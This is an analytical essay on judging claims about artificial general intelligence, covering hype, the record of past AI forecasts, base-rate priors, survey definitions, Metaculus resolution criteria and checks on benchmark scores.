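These estimates assume that somebody could eventually expose a false claim. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI avoid this risk. Ordinary hype concerns a product that people can soon try, so disappointment can come quickly. "Deep hype" is the promise of a transformed civilisation at some undefined time. Such a promise is almost impossible to check in the present, which lets attention and investment continue for years.

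In this account, uncertainty about AGI helps its promoters. Nobody has settled what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive or how it would make money. Its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics are also uncertain. Investors with different expectations can therefore back the same project. Belsunces Gonçalves gives a large role to "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies presented with the authority of science as if they were nearly real. Venture capitalists look for companies that might grow enormously, so they encourage founders to promise a great deal. Even warnings of human extinction make the technology seem more important and its builders more necessary.

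The main example is OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, which valued the company at $300 billion although researchers disagreed about what AGI meant. The theory explains how a vague promise could attract that money. But Belsunces Gonçalves analyses statements by AI leaders and does not test the theory against funding data, so it is unclear how much investors would have paid for OpenAI's existing products and research without talk of AGI.

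Some of the promises are easier to check than the theory implies. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and Sam Altman's January 2025 prediction that AI agents would soon join the workforce. The claim that deep hype often continues "without delivering tangible progress" fits AGI companies poorly, because their systems have improved enormously.

### When investors are right, and when money buys capability

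Investors may also be responding to real information. A company may change its name because its plans have changed, and professional investors seem partly able to tell when that is the case. Li found that a typical increase in a company's share of AI staff was associated with about 0.28 more AI-focused funds holding its shares, compared with only 0.05 more for a typical increase in talk about AI. The increase associated with talk disappeared if the company had no AI staff over the following year. The dotcom results are harder to explain this way, since companies with little internet business gained as much as the others.

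The money that labels attract can produce capability, which is a more serious complication for the view that labels merely attract money. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which suggested that language models perform better as they get larger. Larger models need more chips and electricity. A laboratory that raises billions on a vague promise can spend them on training a larger model, and the promise may then come partly true because people believed it. The label would have helped to cause the capability, even if it did not reliably describe the laboratory's systems when investors first heard it.

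This works only if the technique improves with spending. Expert systems relied on hand-written rules, and extra money improved them slowly. It also matters what the money pays for. In Li's data, companies with more AI staff went on to file more AI patents for at least two years, while talk had little or no such effect. Patents are an imperfect measure of ability. Still, a company can use staff and computers to build AI directly, whereas a jump in its share price brings in cash only if it sells new shares.

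## Setting a starting estimate from past forecasts

If a claim from somebody who profits by it should barely change an estimate, the forecaster needs an estimate to begin with. Many people take theirs from the field's history of failed predictions. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers promised general intelligence before.
2. The promises failed.
3. Today's promises resemble the old ones.
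4. Therefore people should discount today's promises.

People are usually right to doubt a builder who has missed several deadlines, but they know how many deadlines the builder had and how late each job finished. The equivalent facts are less clear for AI forecasts, so their history supports a smaller discount than the argument implies.

### What the early researchers promised

Muehlhauser (2016), working for the funder Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources of many famous predictions for forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or something close to it. Surveys use HLMI to mean machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Muehlhauser concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973.

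Some of the predictions deserve their reputation for overoptimism. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that machines would be designing ever better machines by 1978. By 1970, he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

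Two of the best-known quotations are weaker evidence. One is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do", which comes from a passage about the division of labour. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting anything like HLMI. That doubt is fair with regard to cost, but Simon did say that machines would be technically capable of the work, and they were not by 1980.

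The other quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Minsky supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and thought the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor, so it would be unsafe to count this quotation as a failed forecast. Minsky later said he had shared John McCarthy's view that the job might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying anything like that before 1977.

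The optimists also failed to persuade many of their contemporaries. When McCarthy and Minsky argued their case at a 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no computer expert, asked how long he would have to wait. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser thinks he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce after forty hours of study, but might have believed the optimists after fifteen. He can't be sure, he admits, because he knows how the forecasts turned out.

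A 1972 survey, the earliest known, is a better guide to general opinion than any of these quotations. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show adult human intelligence. 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. The first two periods ended in 1992 and 2022, so by most definitions 59% of the respondents were too optimistic, though the 42% who expected it later could still be right.

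### One wave of failures

After about 1973, few experts spoke of HLMI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser thinks the 1980s boom was mainly about expert systems, which were narrow commercial products. The collection of forecasts he used has only three individual predictions of HLMI from between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computer power and had little to do with expert systems.

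The disappointment with expert systems in the 1980s is weak evidence of how well experts forecast AGI, so it shouldn't be counted alongside the 1960s as a second failed promise of general intelligence. The one clear wave of failed promises, in the 1960s, came from a fairly small group of people. That justifies some caution, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from a single wave.

### Always twenty years away

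*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) provides the best-known evidence that today's forecasts resemble the old ones. It analysed 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. In 34 of the 95, the date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction. One popular explanation is that this horizon is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too distant for anyone to prove the researcher wrong before retirement.

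Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts chose similar horizons. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The column recorded how each prediction was justified, so some people, including Good and Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then regrouped the data by occupation. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The samples are small, but a starting estimate may depend on whose predictions a forecaster uses. People who expect AGI soon are probably also more likely to choose a career in it.

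Armstrong and Sotala also compared the fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 with the whole collection. The two groups had much the same horizons, so they inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that this inference doesn't work because of a selection error. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 if it was for 2005, but not if it was for 2060. Any list of failures will therefore contain mostly short horizons, however good the longer forecasts are.

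The collection is also a narrow sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a cleaned version came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, dates given in surveys tend to be about a decade later than those in public statements by similar people. This is probably because people who expect AI sooner are keener to publish their forecasts.

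The cleaned data support part of the third premise, because predictions from before and after 2000 have similar horizons. But the six from before 1980 were more optimistic than later ones, so the resemblance is weakest for the predictions that people usually cite as failures.

In large surveys of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 45 years away, and 2060 in the 2022 survey, 38 years away. In October 2023, when Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, it was 2047, or 24 years away. If researchers had simply kept repeating a comfortable 45-year horizon, the 2023 median would have been 2068.

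Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power had also shifted towards earlier dates. They consider the signal stronger because several methods agree, but it is probably not much stronger, since the forecasters follow the same news and read one another's work. The shift shows that researchers have been responding to events, but it doesn't show that 2047 is correct.

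### Forecasts that were too slow

Discounting forecasts of AGI makes sense if forecasters usually expect too much. Nobody can score most of those forecasts yet, but people have scored many predictions about particular abilities. Since about 2021, the biggest errors in predicting what AI systems can do have mostly been underestimates.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 surveys on 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay, which took some judgement. The 2016 experts did well, predicting six milestones too early and six too late. All nine milestones that had been reached from the 2022 survey came sooner than the experts expected, and they had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. ChatGPT reached five of the nine about three months after the survey closed, while the experts had expected those five to take between four and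 ten years.

Alexander suspects that experts in both 2016 and 2022 gave tasks of medium difficulty five to ten years because that sounded reasonable. That estimate happened to be right in 2016, but by 2022 some of those tasks were only months away. Choosing a timeline because it sounds reasonable is supposed to make AI forecasts too optimistic, but it can make them too pessimistic once progress speeds up.

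The largest change between the two surveys was in mathematics. The 2016 experts expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal by 2066, and the 2022 experts expected it by 2037, 29 years sooner. A change this large fits Armstrong and Sotala's warning that it is much harder to predict the timing of progress that depends on new insight than of progress that takes only work and money. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical questions.

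Professional forecasters also underestimated the speed of AI progress. A 2022 tournament included 169 experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated scores on three other AI tests. These four misses probably share one cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

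Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 questions from a forecasting website and found no overall bias. The forecasters underestimated AI systems' test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. The argument from past hype would lead one to expect the reverse.

The latest full set of scores covers forecasts for 2025. According to a review for the research group Epoch AI, most of the 421 forecasters were early in their careers, and half of the group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. If people who expect AGI soon habitually exaggerate, this group's forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

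| Question | Level when forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
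| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were too high for software repair and public concern, close on two tests, and too low on the other two tests and revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that a current one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. Forecasts of early dates can still overestimate progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but their worst results came from predicting too much progress in software repair and machine learning research.

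Skill at these questions doesn't show whose date for AGI is right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The scores do undermine the assumption that AI forecasts are usually too optimistic. They give no good reason to move every AGI date later or earlier.

### What seventy failed years are worth

The argument from past hype also rests on the fact that people have tried to build AGI for seventy years without succeeding. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) calculates how much that should lower the estimated probability of AGI. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. His method is to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI and that AGI has not arrived.

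In the simplest version, each year is one attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Suppose the person starts by giving the first year a chance of 1/v. This is like having already watched v imaginary attempts, one of which succeeded. Each real failure adds one more attempt to the total, so after n failed years the chance for the next year is:

1 / (v + n)

To get the chance of success within the next m years, first work out the chance that all of them fail:

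(v + n − 1)/(v + n) × (v + n)/(v + n + 1) × … × (v + n + m − 2)/(v + n + m − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (v + n − 1)/(v + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

m / (v + n + m − 1)

The table applies the formula to a ten-year period, before any failures and after the seventy years from 1956 to 2026.

| Chance given to the first year | Chance within ten years, at the start | Chance within ten years, after 70 failures |
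| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 20 | 34% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The top row uses the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for cases where only past results are known. Davidson rejects it here because it would have made AGI seem almost certain within a decade of the Dartmouth workshop. He prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, with a central estimate of 1 in 300. He bases this partly on 11 ambitious scientific and technical efforts that took a median of 75 years to succeed, and partly on how rarely a technology transforms work. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

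With a starting chance of 1 in 300, seventy years of failure lower the estimate only from 3.2% to 2.6%. The estimate starts low because ambitious projects usually take a long time, and somebody who expects a long wait learns little from seventy years without success. The result also depends on how firmly the person holds their initial belief. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) shows that a hundred failures would cut a chance of 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 under the rule above, but only to 1 in 110 for somebody who started as if they had already seen ten successes in a thousand attempts.

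Decades without AGI count much more against the early optimists than against cautious forecasters. Suppose that in 1956 someone thought two views equally likely. An optimistic view like Simon's put the chance of AGI in the first year at 1 in 20, which gives even odds of success within 19 years. A cautious view put it at 1 in 300. Averaging the two gives a 19% chance of AGI within the first ten years. The chance of seventy years without AGI was 21% under the optimistic view and 81% under the cautious one. After those seventy years, the person should give the optimistic view a weight of about 21% and the cautious view 79%, which makes the chance of AGI in the next ten years about 4%.

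The argument from past hype works well against anyone who still believes what Simon believed in 1957, but it is much weaker against a forecaster today who thinks that AGI was always going to take several decades of work and vastly more computing power, and that both have now largely been supplied.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most obvious simplification is that it treats every year alike. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. The failure to build AGI on an IBM 704 gives us very little evidence about what people can build with a modern data centre.

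Davidson partly corrects for this by counting attempts in other ways. If each 1% increase in total research counts as an attempt, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system counts instead, the estimate is 15%. His overall estimate, made in 2021, was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

The formula also assumes that everyone agrees the seventy years were failures, but people who think the language models of 2023 were already AGI would disagree.

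Above all, the formula leaves out direct evidence about current systems. It gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years whether the best machines can barely hold a conversation or reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Davidson acknowledged this omission in 2021 and thought it made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. Today's systems are so much more capable that leaving them out probably makes the figures too low.

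A starting estimate between about 3% and 15% for AGI in Davidson's sense by 2036 is defensible, as long as the forecaster treats it as an estimate made before looking at current systems. Forecasters who start there have already counted the years of failed attempts, so they shouldn't lower the estimate again for past hype. For those who start instead from the 2023 survey, which gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047, only what has happened since October 2023 is new evidence, because the researchers who answered it had already seen ChatGPT.

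## Turning a claim into a question that can be settled

A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2036 needs a way to tell, in 2036, whether it has arrived. Because definitions of AGI differ so much, the forecaster has to write resolution criteria, the conditions under which AGI will count as having arrived, before anyone knows the answer.

### Removing the name

Drew McDermott described a version of this problem in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), before he chaired the 1984 panel on the AI boom. Programmers can name the parts of a program whatever they like, and McDermott complained that AI researchers picked names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be proved. McDermott warned that such a researcher may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in *Wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

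McDermott's remedy was to call the loop "G0034" and then try to convince somebody that G0034 does some part of understanding. If nobody is convinced, most of the evidence came from the old name. His example was the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Simon and a colleague. He thought its name had caused needless excitement and suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

A neutral name removes a suggestion but puts nothing in its place. To get from there to a question that somebody can settle, a forecaster has to add six things:

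1. the tasks, and who picks them;
2. the success rate that counts as a pass;
3. the conditions, including tools, instructions and any human help;
4. the cost;
5. the human comparison, which means saying which people, with what training and how much time;
6. the date, who decides, and what happens if nobody runs the test.

A prediction needs more than a date before it can be settled. Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes a yearly *State of AI Report*, ended the list of nine predictions in the 2026 edition with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that the prediction comes without a definition. Benaich does grade his old predictions. Of the previous year's ten, two came true, five came partly true and three failed. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, not just the easiest,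 but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

### Four questions about the AGI era

Greg Brockman's remark in September 2026 that "we are now in the AGI era" is harder to turn into a question, because it has no date either. Without the label, it means only that some period has begun. His reasons are more useful, since they refer to computer work, speed and unfamiliar tasks. Together with the words "general" and "era", they suggest four questions. The thresholds in these questions are illustrative, and a forecaster could defend others.

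1. Office work: by 31 December 2027, will an AI system on general sale complete at least 90% of 200 office tasks without help? An independent tester picks the tasks after the system's release, from forms, spreadsheets and bookings that experienced office workers get right at least 90% of the time. The system may take no longer than those workers and cost no more than their wages.
2. Breadth: by the same date, will one system match professionals in at least eight of ten desk occupations? The tester draws the occupations at random from an official list and collects 30 real assignments in each. The system matches an occupation if reviewers who don't know who did the work rate its version at least as good as an experienced professional's in half of the assignments.
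3. Learning: by the same date, will a system learn an unfamiliar job as fast as a new employee? The system and 20 recruits get the same manuals and the same corrections for four weeks. The answer is yes if the system's error rate in the fourth week is no higher than the recruits' median.
4. Effect: will official statistics for 2030 put US employment in office and administrative jobs at least 20% below its 2025 level?

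The question for any of the first three tests should be void if no independent tester has run that test within six months of the deadline. Otherwise a "no" might mean only that nobody ran it.

Separate answers to these questions are more informative than a single verdict on AGI. A system that passed only the office test would be a good clerical product. One that also passed the breadth test but failed the learning test could do many desk jobs well on the first day, though it might need retraining whenever a job changed. The employment question concerns the "era" and is poor evidence of ability, since a recession could produce a yes and slow adoption could produce a no.

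Other forecasters have also turned to groups of questions. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere mentions a colleague who knew of at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" measurable. One way to handle this variety is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. Sempere concedes that this takes more resources and that forecasting many very similar questions can be dull.

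Sempere also points out that companies often redesign work instead of automating it as it stands. A restaurant owner might choose a menu that machines can cook, and portable music players gave people another way to hear music without automating the concert hall. A test built from today's assignments, like the one for breadth, could miss such a change, and better wording would not easily fix that.

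### All tasks or all jobs

Seemingly harmless wording can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, analysed the 2023 survey of AI researchers. In it, 1,714 respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

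| Survey | Even chance of machines doing all tasks | Even chance of machines doing all jobs | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Jobs consist largely of tasks, so machines that did every task better than people should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the dates are so far apart. They note that only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents also answered the jobs question after questions about particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through examples may have made automation seem harder.

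An earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds two possibilities. Respondents may have pictured physical work only when thinking about jobs, or read the jobs question as one about adoption despite the instruction.

The survey's data fit the physical explanation poorly. When respondents named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do, 91 answers were in computing and mathematics and 77 in science. Of the five most common categories, only health care involves much physical work. Confusion with adoption is a more plausible explanation, because even specialists make that mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe the jobs estimate as requiring "economic deployment", which the question explicitly excluded. But nobody seems to have tested these explanations against one another, and several may be partly right.

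Even the form of the answer affected the forecast. Half of the respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and the other half gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. Answers in the first format implied an even chance of HLMI in 34 years, while those in the second implied 17 years. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools answers to the tasks and jobs questions and gets a median of 2073. Pooling is reasonable if the two questions describe the same event, but respondents did not treat them as the same, so 2073 is hard to interpret as anyone's forecast of a specific event.

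The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), used a tighter definition. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Among panelists, who answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

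These dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall even-odds date is around 2057.

The superforecasters' date of 2047 does not confirm the same date in the earlier survey either, because the definitions differ. The new definition leaves out physical work, which should make the date earlier, but it also sets a high standard in every desk occupation.

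Surveys can also define the same abbreviation differently. In the survey that the AI Futures Project helps to run, HLMI means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and the median forecast was 2030. Leaving out physical tasks probably explains part of the gap from 2047. The choice of respondents may also explain part of it. They were a mostly junior group, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed their forecasts for 2025.

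### Definitions that somebody could test

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale that rates breadth separately from skill. An "Emerging AGI" is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent AGI" reaches the median of skilled adults on most such tasks, an "Expert AGI" the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso AGI" the 99th. Superintelligence outperforms everybody. Morris and colleagues classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI and knew of no Competent AGI. The scale lets researchers report progress without declaring that AGI has arrived, but the paper left the list of tasks for later work, so a developer could still choose tasks its own system does well.

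*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, defines an AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human intelligence and makes each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. The score for mathematics rose from 4 to 10, and the score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

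The profile of scores is more useful than the total, because a system could score 90 and still forget each day's work overnight, which would make it a poor employee. The equal weights are also a convention. Psychologists developed the underlying tests to measure differences between people, so the tests may leave out abilities that nearly everyone has but a machine lacks.

Shane Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He has proposed a test in two stages. The system first attempts a broad set of tasks for which human results are known, and then a team spends some months looking for an ordinary cognitive task that it fails. The search makes it harder to pass by preparing for a known test, but the result depends on how hard the team looks. Digg reported in November 2026 that Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before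 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, has proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The answer could not be in the training data unless later texts slipped in. But almost no human would pass, so a system could fail and still have every ability of an ordinary adult. A pass would be strong evidence of scientific creativity, but it would reveal little about whether the system could do routine work such as running a payroll.

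| Definition | What it requires | Already met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth alone, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use the term | Tasks that nobody directly trained the system to do | Yes, by 2023 |
| DeepMind's Emerging AGI | Unskilled human level across many tasks | Yes, by 2023 |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Plausibly, depending on the tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points across ten abilities | Not by GPT-5, with 57 |
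| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation, within a cost limit | Not in most panelists' view in May 2026 |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Whatever people can typically do mentally | Not by Legg's own estimate |
| Hassabis's physics test | General relativity from the knowledge of 1911 | No |

### How Metaculus's questions have aged

The forecasting website Metaculus has two widely quoted questions about AGI, and thousands of forecasts rest on their exact wording. The easier one asks when somebody will announce a "weakly general" AI system. A single system has to do four things:

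- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
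- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the game. But these are three different models, and The Decoder notes that one system must have all the skills and also be able to explain how it works. Newer models could very probably repeat the older ones' results, so the single-system requirement is probably not what keeps the question open.

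The details are harder to judge. Training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more than nine SAT exams, and outsiders usually can't check. No program ever won the Loebner Prize's silver medal, and the contest has been defunct for years. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". Its five forecasters had predicted the award for about 2031. AI companies also now have little commercial reason to train a general model on the game under the stated limits.

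The forecasts have moved oddly as a result. The Decoder reported that the median date for weakly general AI fell from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. Around the end of 2024, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of October 2026. In the second half of 2026 the median was 3 September 2027, 20 months later than the January 2026 date, even though the systems had improved enormously.

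Part of that movement is automatic, because forecasters have to push their dates back when a predicted event fails to happen. But it also suggests that they are now estimating when somebody will meet outdated conditions and announce it. Reading the later date as evidence of slowing progress would be a serious mistake.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, score high on a broad academic exam and on programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a detailed model car from instructions. The median forecast was April 2030 in early 2025 and 8 November 2030 in the second half of 2026. The middle half of the later forecasts ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Software alone cannot meet the robot condition, so this forecast is partly about robotics and should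 not be used to date when AI can do most desk work.

Either a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers is enough to settle the easier question, according to a copy of the rules credited to Our World in Data (2023). If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. A developer's statement is weak evidence when the developer gains from the label, so a demonstration by outsiders would be much safer.

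### Meeting the criteria without the ability

Even with precise criteria, a system can satisfy every written condition and still lack the ability that made the question interesting. Developers can train for a known list of tasks, and the person writing the question can't foresee every shortcut. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on the betting site Manifold, gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the harder Metaculus question will not deserve to be called AGI. The market is tiny, so the figure deserves little weight. Its creator also decides the outcome by whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI, which brings back the vagueness that the criteria were meant to remove.

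The opposite failure is just as possible, as *Montezuma's Revenge* illustrates. A system could have the ability that mattered and miss an irrelevant condition.

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid both failures by letting a majority of its expert panel decide whether AGI, as defined, exists. The panelists can ignore a trivial failure or reject a pass that depends on a trick. But forecasters have to predict the panelists' opinions as well as the technology, and panelists may apply the definition differently. The institute's own article puts the threshold at the 90th percentile in the main text, but a footnote describes it as beating "the top human performance", which is much stricter.

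Strict criteria work better for questions due within a year or two, when the tests are still likely to exist and the author can foresee most of the loopholes. For a question that may stay open until 2050, a panel is probably less risky, provided that its members apply a written definition and publish their reasons. In either case, it helps to test the criteria before publishing on two invented systems, a narrow one that should fail and a capable but unusual one that should pass.

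### If AGI is not a single event

Some critics think that better criteria for AGI answer the wrong question. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden, large effects. Everyone can see whether a nuclear test worked, but AI spreads through an economy slowly, as people redesign their work around it. A declaration of AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no particular reason to act that day.

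In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term AGI creates an illusion of consensus among people with different goals and hides choices about which abilities are worth building. They would prefer researchers to state specific goals and accept that there are several. Even Goertzel, who promoted the term, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

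These arguments are persuasive against treating one date as the moment when everything changes, but less so against forecasting any threshold at all, because some narrower thresholds could matter a great deal. One candidate is when AI can do an AI laboratory's coding in place of its staff, since that could speed up the development of the next systems. People can disagree about when this will happen without agreeing on what AGI means. Lee reports that the AI Futures Project forecasts this milestone, which it calls the "automated coder", and that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, expected it in 2028.

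A perfect definition would not end the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues observe that even when the definition is fixed, people in the same organisation with similar training and the same data reach very different conclusions. A good question exposes such a disagreement and eventually settles it, and narrower questions do so sooner.

In the same survey as its AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasters got feedback on this question within weeks, but most of them expected to wait decades for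 an answer about AGI.

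## Checking the test results behind a claim

Companies usually support a claim about a new model with its scores on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that people use to compare AI systems. A score is narrower than a claim of AGI, and outsiders can often check it. Six checks help a reader decide how much weight it deserves:

1. Does the test measure what its name says? If it doesn't, models that score well on it may do badly on other tests of the same ability.
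2. Could the answers have been in the training data? If they were, scores drop when testers write new questions of the same kind.
3. What setup did the model have? If the setup did much of the work, the score changes a lot when somebody alters the tools, memory or budget but keeps the same model.
4. Who ran the test? If the developer published the best of many runs, outsiders who repeat the test tend to get a lower score. It is also a warning if no outsider can repeat it.
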